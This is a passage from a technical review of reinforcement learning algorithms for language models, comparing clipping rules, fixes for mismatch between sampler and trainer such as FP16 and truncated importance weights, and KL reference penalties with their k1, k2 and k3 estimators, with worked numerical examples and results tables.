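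Li and colleagues trained four models with GRPO, Clip-Higher and BandPO, repeating each experiment three times. They also tested a relaxed version of BandPO that kept its loose limits for rare tokens but widened those for common tokens to match Clip-Higher. The scores below are average accuracies on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and an easier competition, AMC 2023:

| Model size | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Relaxed BandPO | BandPO |
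|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 37.4% | 39.5% | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 20.5% | 22.0% |
| 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 50.6% | 51.4% |
| 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.2% | 47.4% |

BandPO had the highest average for every model. For the two smallest models, the relaxed version did no better than Clip-Higher, so BandPO's lead depended on stricter limits for common tokens. For the two larger models, most of the lead remained without those limits. The results therefore give some support to both halves of Qi and colleagues' argument, although the importance of each half seems to vary by model.

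On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO's advantage over Clip-Higher also depended on the KL limit. With limits of 0.03 and 0.10 instead of 0.05, BandPO averaged 20.4% and 20.3%, slightly below Clip-Higher. Li and colleagues compared these settings on the same tests used for the main results, which probably makes BandPO look a little better than it is. Clip-Higher also preserved entropy about as well as BandPO, so higher entropy alone cannot explain the difference in accuracy.

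### Dropping the hard limit

Another response is to stop removing gradients altogether. MiniMax (2025), in *MiniMax-M1*, introduced CISPO, which caps the weight of a token's gradient instead:

$$\min(w_t, C)\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

CISPO treats the capped weight as a constant when it computes the gradient. PPO would give no gradient to a successful token with a ratio of 100, whereas CISPO with a cap of 5 gives it a gradient with weight 5, which raises its probability further. The cap stops a few rare tokens from dominating the update, but it does not limit how far the policy can move. For an unsuccessful token, the downward push weakens as the ratio falls but never stops.

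MiniMax developed CISPO after noticing that clipping often removed the gradients of words such as "However" and "Wait" after the first update on a batch. MiniMax made 16 updates per batch, so clipping could exclude these words from most of the training. On a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO matched DAPO's score on the 2024 AIME in half as many steps. MiniMax then used CISPO to train a 456-billion-parameter model.

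Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) provide independent support in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They compared several training objectives and found that CISPO and GSPO both reached higher performance than DAPO. They chose CISPO for their final recipe, which remained stable in a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, far more computation than most comparisons of clipping rules use.

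Qi and colleagues had much less success with CISPO. It collapsed suddenly in one of their large experiments, deteriorated in another, and failed in their smaller stability tests. In six settings, Yao and colleagues tried an objective with no limit on movement. It sometimes performed very well, but accuracy dropped during training in three of the settings. For a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

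Numerical precision may explain part of the disagreement. MiniMax and Khatri and colleagues both computed the model's final layer at 32-bit precision, which reduces small numerical differences between the programs that generate responses and those that train on them. Qi and colleagues used a lower precision in their stability tests to expose problems of this kind. In their large experiments, CISPO's worst collapse also occurred in a mixture-of-experts model trained without a technique that reduces these differences. A hard mask is therefore probably unnecessary in a carefully built system, but it offers some protection in a less accurate one.

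A smooth penalty falls between these approaches because it keeps the gradient but can reverse it when a token's probability moves too far. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues, 2026) applies the quadratic penalty from simple policy optimization (SPO) to language models, in a method called CFPO.

The researchers trained 80 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, varying the number of passes over each batch. GRPO became unstable at about eight passes and collapsed by 16 passes in most configurations. CFPO learned more slowly at first but remained stable for longer, and its final accuracy was similar to GRPO's. CFPO is therefore most useful when developers want to reuse each batch many times.

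CFPO still measures movement by the ratio, so it pulls rare tokens back very strongly. For an advantage of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01 has its usual gradient multiplied by $1-99/0.2=-494$. Divergence regularized policy optimization (DRPO), the method of Yao and colleagues, fixes this by multiplying the penalty by the token's sampling probability:

$$w_t\hat A_t-\frac{|\hat A_t|}{2\delta}\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)\,(w_t-1)^2.$$

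This objective peaks at a probability change of $\delta$, regardless of how rare the token was. With $\delta = 0.2$, the same rise multiplies the gradient by $1-0.0099/0.2$, or about 0.95. If the token's probability moves back towards its old value, the penalty strengthens the gradient.

DRPO matched or beat the best competing method in all six settings, which included models with 1.5 to 35 billion parameters and two low-precision systems. GRPO and SPO often collapsed at low precision. CFPO uses the same penalty as SPO, so it may not be as stable at low precision as it was in the other experiments. DPPO did worse than DRPO on the 30-billion-parameter model at normal precision, but in one low-precision setting it did about as well as DRPO after the researchers raised its threshold from 0.15 to 0.6.

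DRPO's strong results are hard to explain because the reported threshold is $\delta = 12.5$. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so at this threshold the penalty could never reverse a gradient, only multiply it by a number between 0.92 and 1.08. The paper gives the value as $\delta$, but it may refer to the coefficient $1/(2\delta)$, which would make the threshold 0.04. If 12.5 is correct, the method is almost the same as using no limit, and the pull back towards the trust region cannot explain the results.

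### How the methods compare

The methods differ both in how they measure movement and in what they do when it becomes too large:

| Method | Bounded quantity | Unit | Treatment of out-of-range samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, GRPO | Ratio | Token | Removes gradients that push further out |
| DAPO | Ratio, with a higher upper bound | Token | Removes gradients that push further out |
| GSPO | Geometric mean of token ratios | Response | Removes the whole response's gradient if it pushes further out |
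| CISPO | Weight on the gradient | Token | Caps the weight and keeps the gradient |
| DPPO | Estimated total variation or KL divergence | Token | Removes gradients that push further out |
| BandPO | Ratio, with limits from a KL divergence | Token | Removes gradients that push further out |
| CFPO | Ratio, through a penalty | Token | Reverses gradients that push further out |
| DRPO | Change in probability, through a penalty | Token | Reverses gradients that push further out |

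If the stored probabilities are accurate, none of these limits affects the first gradient step of a batch. The methods differ only on later steps, so the number of steps per batch matters when comparing results. Li and colleagues took four steps per batch, Qi and colleagues took four or eight in their large experiments, and MiniMax took 16. With only two steps, a method may offer little of the benefit it shows with 16, or may look safe even though it would fail with 16.

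## When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Clipping assumes that the probability stored with each token is the one the policy had when training began on the batch. Reinforcement learning systems for large language models often break this assumption because a fast inference engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, writes the responses and a separate training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, computes the gradient updates. Both engines load the same parameters but do the arithmetic differently, so they get different probabilities for the same token. The difference is usually small, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and FSDP a probability of 0.

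### Where the gap comes from

Much of the gap is rounding error. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If a program adds 0.003 to 1 twice and rounds to BF16 after each addition, the result is still 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.006, which rounds up to 1.0078. The result depends on the order of the additions, and the sampler and trainer use different kernels that add in different orders. The sampler also generates a response one token at a time, while the trainer processes all the tokens in parallel.

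Mixture-of-experts models can turn a tiny rounding error into a large one. A router scores the model's experts for each token and uses only the few with the highest scores. If two experts are nearly tied for the last slot, the sampler and the trainer may pick different ones and then process the token with different parameters.

Asynchronous training adds a gap unrelated to rounding, because the sampler keeps generating responses with old parameters instead of waiting for the trainer's updates.

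Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured the numerical gap and the gap from stale parameters separately in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. When the sampler used 8-bit numbers (FP8), the numerical gap stayed at about 0.02 nats per token for all 40 training steps. When the sampler kept its initial parameters, the gap from stale parameters grew about a hundredfold. They also list mistakes that developers can fix through configuration. For example, an engine may exclude unlikely tokens when it samples but return the probabilities from before the exclusion.

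### A ratio of 1.3 before any update

Suppose the sampler draws a token that it gave a probability of 0.010, and the trainer, with the same parameters, gives that token a probability of 0.013. The probability ratio is then 1.3 before any training update. If the token has a positive advantage and the upper clipping limit is 1.2, clipping removes the token's gradient at the first step.

Many systems avoid this by having the trainer recompute the old probabilities. The stored value becomes 0.013 and the ratio starts at exactly 1. If an update then raises the token's probability to 0.015, the recomputed ratio is 1.15, which is inside the range. The policy that wrote the token gave it 0.010, however, so the full ratio is 1.5. Let $q$ be the sampler's probability, $p_{\text{old}}$ the trainer's probability with the same parameters, and $p$ the current one. Then

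$$\frac{p}{q} = \frac{p}{p_{\text{old}}}\times\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q}.$$

*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the two factors the update ratio (here 1.15) and the mismatch ratio (here 1.3). With recomputation, the clipping rule applies only to the update ratio. The mismatch remains because the sampler generated the data, but the clipped objective does not account for it. The documentation of verl, a training library, calls this a three-policy framework, in which one policy collects the data, another anchors the clipping, and the third is being trained.

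The mismatch biases the gradient even when the advantages are exact. Suppose the sampler chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, while the trainer's policy gives each 0.5. Both choices have an advantage of −1, so there is no reason to prefer either. If the data came from the trainer's own policy, the updates from A and B would cancel on average. Because 60% of the samples are A, the average update instead lowers A's log-odds and moves the trainer further from the sampler. If both advantages were +1, the average update would move it closer. Weighting each sample by its mismatch ratio, 0.83 for A and 1.25 for B, makes the updates cancel on average again.

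### The stability tests

In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a test to distinguish unstable training from problems that are too hard. They had a 1.5-billion-parameter model answer each problem in a mathematics dataset 40 times and kept the 1,460 problems that it got right between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound method should approach 100% accuracy on these problems. Failure suggests a problem with the method, although success does not show that it will work elsewhere.

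Mostly the same researchers reused the test in the DPPO paper. Qi and colleagues sampled eight responses to each of 64 problems, took four gradient steps per batch and trained in BF16.

| Method | Limit on movement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient with full token ratios | None | Collapsed |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | None | Collapsed earlier |
| MiniRL | Clipping against recomputed probabilities | Collapsed |
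| MiniRL with weights capped at 3 | Clipping against recomputed probabilities | Collapsed earlier |
| DPPO, total variation or KL | Divergence from the sampler's probabilities | Stable, nearly 100% |

In the methods that collapsed, the gap between sampler and trainer kept growing before the collapse. The FP16 experiments showed the same pattern, and Qi and colleagues suggest using the gap as an early warning. It isn't clear why the gap grows. The sampler receives the trainer's new parameters after every batch, so the simple bias described above can't explain the growth alone. The numerical gap that Li and colleagues measured did not grow, but 40 steps may have been too few to see growth.

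MiniRL's failure could have come from its ratio rule instead of its anchor, so Qi and colleagues took the stable KL version of DPPO and changed only the anchor, using the trainer's recomputed probabilities instead of the sampler's. It collapsed too, which is fairly strong evidence that the choice of anchor matters. Suppose the sampler gave a token 0.9, the trainer recomputes 0.7, and the limit is a change of 0.15. If the change is measured from 0.7, the update may push the token down to 0.55, which is 0.35 below the probability that generated the data. If it is measured from 0.9, the token is already 0.2 lower, which is past the limit, so the update doesn't push it down further.

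Anchoring to the sampler also avoids the extra forward pass needed to recompute probabilities, which is roughly a quarter of the trainer's work if a backward pass takes twice as much computation as a forward pass. Anchoring this way lets the limit act on the first gradient step. In the collapses described earlier, with one update per batch, the ratio was always 1, so the limit never acted.

The researchers then looked for the smallest restriction that would stop the collapse. They started from an unrestricted policy gradient and blocked a token's update only if its advantage was negative and its probability had fallen at least 0.5 below the sampler's value, for example from 0.9 to 0.3. This stabilised training, but raising the threshold to 0.8 or measuring the fall from recomputed probabilities did not.

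Such updates never made up more than 0.5% of the total. Qi and colleagues suspect that harshly penalising tokens to which the model assigns high probability damages what it has already learned. But many of these falls probably weren't caused by the updates. Four steps at the tiny learning rates common in this kind of training should rarely halve a likely token's probability, whereas rounding can make the two engines give it completely different probabilities. The failure of the recomputed version also suggests this, because recomputing hides the part of the fall that comes from the engines' disagreement. If so, the mask works largely by ignoring tokens on which the engines disagree. All of these tests used one small model.

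### Truncated weights

Yao and colleagues' remedy is to keep the usual update but multiply it by the mismatch ratio, up to a cap:

$$\min\left(\frac{p_{\text{old}}}{q},\,C\right).$$

The token that went from 0.010 to 0.013 gets a weight of 1.3, while a token with a mismatch ratio of 100 gets a weight of only $C$, so it cannot dominate the batch. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems*, the conference paper on the method, reports that it improves ordinary BF16 training and stabilises training even when the sampler uses much lower precision. Several training libraries, including verl and OpenRLHF, have added it.

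Qi and colleagues found a smaller benefit in the FP16 paper. On the 1,460 problems, GRPO with recomputed probabilities peaked at 73% in one training library and 84% in another before it collapsed. Truncated weights raised the peaks to 82% and 88%, but training still collapsed. In the DPPO paper, Qi and colleagues called truncation harmful, because both methods failed sooner and did much worse with a cap of 3 than without one. They suggest that the cap mostly affects rare tokens, whose ratios vary the most, and so weakens what the policy learns from them.

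These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the comparisons differ. Yao and colleagues added a capped correction to a method that had none. In the DPPO paper, Qi and colleagues added a cap to a method that already had a full correction. A capped weight could easily be better than no weight and worse than a complete one. Qi and colleagues also used a cap of 5 in their larger experiments, including the successful DPPO runs, so a cap is not always harmful.

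Li and colleagues' results suggest that the source of the mismatch matters as well. They trained the 0.6-billion-parameter model on Countdown, the arithmetic puzzle, three times with each method. They also tested score centering, a method by Marek and Ryabinin that computes the average push the sampler's choices would give at each position and subtracts it. In the example with A and B, it would subtract exactly the unwanted push. Accuracy after 40 steps was:

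| Correction | FP8 sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Truncated weights, cap of 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The model started at 8.2%, and training without a mismatch reached 46.5%. The test had only 64 problems, so the differences among the three corrections for the FP8 sampler may be noise. The differences were much larger for the stale sampler, where truncated weights were clearly better than centering, but neither came close to removing the damage.

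A numerical gap between the sampler and the trainer adds roughly the same bias to every step, but the bias from a stale sampler grows. It moves the trainer further from the sampler, which makes the next step more biased. Weighting samples by their probability ratios weakens this loop only while most ratios are near 1. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below half the batch at step 11, and the policy began to depart from normal training at the same step.

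### Finer arithmetic

FP16 also has 16 bits, but it uses more of them for precision and fewer for range than BF16 does. The next number after 1 is about 1.001, so the spacing there is one-eighth of BF16's. In FP16, both orders of the earlier addition give the same result. However, FP16's largest value is about 66,000, and very small gradients can round to zero. To avoid this rounding, training programs multiply the loss by a large number, then divide the gradients by the same number before the update.

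Qi and colleagues report that the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. On the 1,460 problems, an ordinary importance-weighted policy gradient in FP16 reached 99%, compared with 95% for the best correction in BF16. On the 2024 AIME, the scores were 39% and 34%, respectively. The choice of algorithm hardly mattered in FP16.

Two results suggest that the gain comes from the closer match between sampler and trainer, not from more precise arithmetic producing better answers. The untrained model scored about the same in BF16, FP16 and 32-bit arithmetic, and BF16 training became stable when the sampler used 32 bits, though this made generation almost three times slower. FP16 training was also more stable than BF16 training in a 14-billion-parameter model, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and a 3-billion-parameter model from another family.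 The 3-billion-parameter model broke down after about 150 steps in BF16.

FP16 removes a mismatch that importance weights cannot fix. Even with the weights, training optimises the trainer's probabilities, but users get responses from an inference engine whose probabilities are slightly different. Qi and colleagues think this mismatch contributes to the lower scores in BF16.

This is the best-supported remedy for rounding errors, but it does nothing about stale parameters, and the researchers warn that very large models could exceed FP16's range. Developers who want faster generation are also moving to FP8, which increases the disagreement between sampler and trainer again. Yao and colleagues, led from Tencent's Hunyuan laboratory, used FP8 in the sampler alone or in both programs in the low-precision DRPO experiments described earlier, in which GRPO and SPO often collapsed. Developers who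 choose FP8 for speed therefore need an algorithm that tolerates some disagreement.

### Replaying expert choices

For mixture-of-experts models, routing replay records which experts the sampler used for each token and makes the trainer use the same ones. This prevents near-ties in router scores from sending a token through different parameters in the sampler and the trainer, but rounding errors inside each expert remain.

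Qi and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model with and without replay. CISPO's sudden collapse, mentioned earlier, happened without replay. Replay improved DPPO, but even without it DPPO did better than GRPO and CISPO did with it. Many researchers consider replay necessary for models of this kind. These runs suggest that replay is useful but that a suitable limit on policy movement can matter more, at least for this model.

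### Discarding responses and refreshing the sampler

A stricter approach multiplies the token mismatch ratios together and drops the whole response if the product exceeds a cap. In the FP16 paper's BF16 tests, this was the only correction to GRPO that did not collapse, and it produced the 95% and 34% scores above. It learned slowly because whole-response ratios vary widely. With the paper's cap of 3, an average log-ratio of 0.00014 per token is enough to exclude an 8,000-token response, so the rule can drop long responses even when every token's ratio is close to 1.

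Asynchronous systems such as AReaL and PipelineRL limit how old the sampler's parameters can get. The right limit depends on how fast the policy is changing. Li and colleagues cite Song and colleagues' finding that asynchronous GRPO becomes unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps between sampler refreshes reaches a roughly fixed value. Doubling the learning rate would then require refreshing the sampler twice as often. Li and colleagues' own runs fit this finding, since halving the learning rate gave the same curve stretched over twice as many steps.

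When Li and colleagues used the trainer's probabilities at the start of each batch as the clipping anchor, accuracy with a stale sampler fell to zero. Recomputing the anchor from the trainer's latest parameters leaves all movement since the sampler's last refresh out of the ratio, so each batch gets a new clipping allowance on top of the earlier drift.

The paper's own method clips against the trainer's probabilities, computed with the sampler's old parameters. It uses centering to handle the numerical gap and refreshes the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half the batch. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the refreshes prevented collapses that clipping alone did not. In the smaller model, the method reached 31.7% accuracy, about the same as truncated weights with centering. The resulting policy's KL divergence from a normally trained policy was only about twice that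 between two normal runs, yet its accuracy was almost 15 points lower.

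## The penalty for departing from a reference model

Clipping measures the policy's movement only from the latest sampling policy, whereas a reference penalty increases with the policy's full distance from a frozen model, however many updates it took to get there.

### The objective and its optimum

Training with the penalty maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

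Here $y$ is a whole response to a given prompt, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount subtracted from the reward for each nat of drift. If $\beta$ is 0.1, a policy that moves 2 nats from the reference model needs an average reward 0.2 higher than the reference model's to offset the penalty.

The best policy for this objective has a simple formula:

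$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Putting this into the objective cancels the reference model:

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence in the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The result is old, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the proof with the coefficient written out.

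He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a paper on training image generators, write the same result as a ratio between two outputs:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one scores a point higher, the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response become 2.7 to 1 with a penalty coefficient of 1, and 22,000 to 1 with a coefficient of 0.1. If the scores are equal, the odds stay the same as in the reference model.

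The formula also applies to tasks in which a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the optimal policy solves it 2.7% of the time at a penalty coefficient of 1 and 99.6% of the time at 0.1. A policy that always answers correctly, and keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among correct answers, has a KL divergence of $\log(1/q)$ nats from the reference model, where $q$ is the reference model's success rate. That is 0.69 nats for a success rate of 50% and 4.6 nats for 1%.

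The formula multiplies the reference probability, so a response the reference model gives zero probability also has zero probability under the optimal policy, whatever its reward. The KL divergence would be infinite if the policy gave such a response any probability. Language models rarely give a token a probability of exactly zero, but very small probabilities have much the same effect. Suppose the reference model gives one response a probability of 0.1 and a better one $10^{-10}$. The optimal policy makes them equally likely only if the better response earns $20.7\beta$ more reward. With a coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, the difference must be 2.07, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

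Removing the penalty would not solve this problem by itself. Training normally starts from the reference model and uses only responses that the policy generates, and the policy would need about ten billion attempts to generate this one.

### The reward as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the formula for the optimal policy is Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the likelihood, and the optimal policy is the posterior.

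In one of their examples, the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Suppose there are only two possible texts, equally likely under the reference model, and their probabilities of being inoffensive are 0.9 and 0.3. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. Halving the coefficient squares the likelihoods to 0.81 and 0.09, so the policy's probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, the same result as updating twice on the same evidence.

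This reading gives a reason for the penalty that does not depend on errors in the reward. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration. They cite reports of less fluent or less varied output in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation.

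Korbak and colleagues also argue that the method succeeds because it minimises a divergence, rather than because it maximises reward. Training on reward alone degrades the model, whereas generative distributional control, which is not reinforcement learning, gets comparable results by minimising a KL divergence to a target distribution. The argument is convincing for open-ended writing, where a model that always produced the same story would be useless, but weaker for a mathematics problem with one answer. They partly concede this, but reply that a model with a full distribution can still express uncertainty, and that combining many sampled answers often works better than taking the most likely one.

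Korbak and colleagues note that the theory gives little help in choosing $\beta$ and does not explain why Bai and colleagues found that reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula for the optimal policy seems to explain part of this growth. If the reference model's rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the optimal policy raises the average reward by $\sigma^2/\beta$ at a KL divergence of $\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, so the gain is $\sigma\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$. However, a policy in the middle of training need not be optimal for any $\beta$.

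### The direction of the divergence

The penalty averages the log-ratio over responses from the current policy, so it penalises adding new behaviour more heavily than dropping old behaviour. If a policy drops responses that hold half of the reference model's probability and scales up the rest, the penalty is only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives any probability to a response that has zero probability under the reference model.

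$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$ averages over the reference model's responses instead, which reverses the penalties. The penalty is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any response the reference model can produce, but moving 10% of the probability to an entirely new response adds only $-\log 0.9$, or 0.105 nats.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, give the optimal policy for a penalty in this second direction:

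$$\pi^*_{\text{rev}}(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the two equally likely responses one point apart, the odds become 2.4 to 1 at a coefficient of 1 and 20 to 1 at 0.1. The first is close to the 2.7 to 1 of the usual penalty, but the second is very far from 22,000 to 1. A small coefficient therefore restrains the policy much more in this direction.

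Tang and Munos call the second direction the reverse KL. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for the first direction, so the formula is a more reliable guide than the name.

### From the reward to the loss

Jaques and colleagues used this kind of penalty to fine-tune sequence models in 2017. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, combined it with PPO and a reward model trained on human judgments. They started from a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million parameters and trained it to summarise articles and to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. PPO maximised the modified reward

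$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $x$ is the prompt. On average, the subtracted term equals the KL penalty.

The penalty was meant to keep the policy's output varied and close to the kind of text on which the reward model was accurate. In the story tasks it also defined part of the goal, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to keep the continuations coherent and on topic.

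For one artificial reward, the researchers estimated the optimal policy's score by drawing many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, PPO's policy still scored well below the optimum at the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. The formula for the optimum therefore describes the policy that training moves toward, but a real run may stop well short of it.

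GRPO moved the penalty from the reward into the loss, which the optimiser differentiates. *SeRL* (2025) contrasts GRPO with RLOO and Reinforce++, which keep the penalty in the reward.

When the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the reward, the penalty becomes part of the advantage, so clipping can remove its effect along with the rest of a token's gradient. A penalty in the loss has its own gradient, which can pull a token's probability back toward the reference model even after clipping has removed the gradient from the task reward. It also works with one update per batch, when clipping never acts.

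### Three estimators

An exact KL divergence over whole responses would require a sum over every response the model could write, so training programs estimate it from the tokens they sample. Let $\ell=\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$ be the log-ratio for a sampled token. Suppose the policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, while the reference model gives them 0.25 and 0.75. The three common estimators are then:

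| Estimator | Formula | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ell$ | 0.693 | −0.405 | 0.144 |
| k2 | $\tfrac12\ell^2$ | 0.240 | 0.082 | 0.161 |
| k3 | $\ell+e^{-\ell}-1$ | 0.193 | 0.095 | 0.144 |

The true divergence is 0.144 nats, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is slightly too high. The extra term in k3 does not change the average, because $e^{-\ell}$, the reference probability divided by the current one, averages 1 over the policy's own samples. The term makes the estimate much steadier and keeps it from ever going negative, as k1 sometimes does.

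### A correct estimate with the wrong gradient

Training needs the gradient of the penalty more than its value, and an estimator can get one right and the other wrong. For an estimator $k$, the gradient of the average has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\nabla k(y)]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[k(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)].$$

The first part of the penalty's gradient comes from the change in the estimate for a given sample, and the second from the change in how often the policy draws that sample. Shah and colleagues explain that putting the estimator in the loss gives only the first part, because automatic differentiation treats the samples as fixed. Putting it in the reward gives only the second.

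In the example with A and B, let the policy's only parameter be the log-odds of A. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and the true gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is 0.275. On fresh samples, the estimators give these average gradients:

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.275 |
| k2 | 0.275 | 0.040 |
| k3 | 0.250 | 0.025 |

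Differentiating k1 gives the gradient of $\log\pi$, because the reference model is fixed. The pushes from A and B cancel, so k1 in the loss adds noise without restraining the policy. Differentiating k2 gives $\ell\,\nabla\log\pi$, which is correct on average even though k2 is a biased estimate. Differentiating k3 gives $(1-e^{-\ell})\nabla\log\pi$, whose average is the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the divergence in the other direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the same three results for the loss.

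Tang and Munos note that k3 restrains the policy only by accident, entirely through the extra term $e^{-\ell}-1$, which was added to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by any constant leaves the estimate correct on average but multiplies the restraint by the same constant. In a small experiment where they could compute the optimal policy for each direction of the KL divergence, training with k3 in the loss converged to the optimum for the direction that k3 does not estimate.

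The gradients of 0.250 and 0.275 are close because the policy is still near the reference model, and they differ more as it moves away. If the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.005 to 0.5, k2 weights its gradient by 4.6 and k3 by 0.99. If it has lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.005, the weights are −4.6 and −99. The policy rarely samples such a token, but k3 produces a very large gradient when it does.

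k3 in the reward can even push the wrong way. Suppose the reference model gives A and B 0.5 each and the policy has moved to 0.9 and 0.1. k3 charges 0.14 for choosing A and 2.39 for choosing B. The policy can reduce its average penalty by choosing B less often, which takes it further from the reference model.

A separate error affects whole responses. Suppose both models choose A or B as the first token with equal probability. After A, the policy's next-token distribution has a divergence of 1 nat from the reference model's, and after B the two distributions match. Choosing A less often would reduce the expected divergence, but a loss computed token by token does not lower A's probability at the first position, because the two models' probabilities already match there. Tang and Munos call this a partial gradient. Putting k1 in the reward avoids the problem if the algorithm counts the penalty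 on later tokens against earlier choices.

### Repairing the gradient

One remedy is to keep k3 for monitoring and use k2's gradient for training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes an option in the verl library, called k3+, that does this with the expression

$$k_2-\text{sg}(k_2)+\text{sg}(k_3),$$

where sg tells the program to treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. The two k2 terms cancel in value, leaving k3, but only the first contributes a gradient.

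This gradient is right only for fresh samples. To correct for data from an older sampling policy, one can multiply the estimator by the token's probability ratio $w$ and differentiate the product. Shah and colleagues credit this correction to Zhang and colleagues' 2025 work on KL-regularised policy gradients, and DeepSeek applied it to k3 in its V3.2 model. The ratio helps even on fresh samples, where its value is 1, because its gradient is not zero and supplies the missing second part. In the example with A and B, including the ratio raises k3's gradient from 0.250 to 0.275.

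The correction works token by token because ratios for whole responses vary too much. As a result, it does not account for an early token's effect on later ones.

*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reduces the noise differently, by replacing the sampled token's log-ratio at each position with the average log-ratio over the whole vocabulary. In the example, every sample would then give 0.144 instead of 0.693 or −0.405. Computing that average requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary.

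### How the estimators perform

Shah and colleagues tested k1 and k3 both in the reward and in the loss. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems, using fresh samples and penalty coefficients from 0.05 to 1. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss. With k1 in the loss, training was unstable in several runs, probably because of the noise k1 adds. With k3 in the reward, it collapsed partly or completely at every coefficient.

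K1 in the reward had higher accuracy than the other stable version. At a coefficient of 0.05, its average lead on the 7-billion-parameter model was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. These are relative differences, averaged over three seeds. On the 8-billion-parameter model, the lead was larger on mathematics (16%) than on the science questions (4%).

The researchers attribute the lead to the correct gradient. That may explain only part of it, because the same coefficient restrains the two versions differently. At small coefficients, the divergence that k3 minimises in the loss allows much less movement, as the odds of 20 to 1 and 22,000 to 1 illustrate. Both versions also did better with smaller coefficients in these experiments. A comparison at equal KL divergence would separate the effect of the gradient from that of a weaker penalty.

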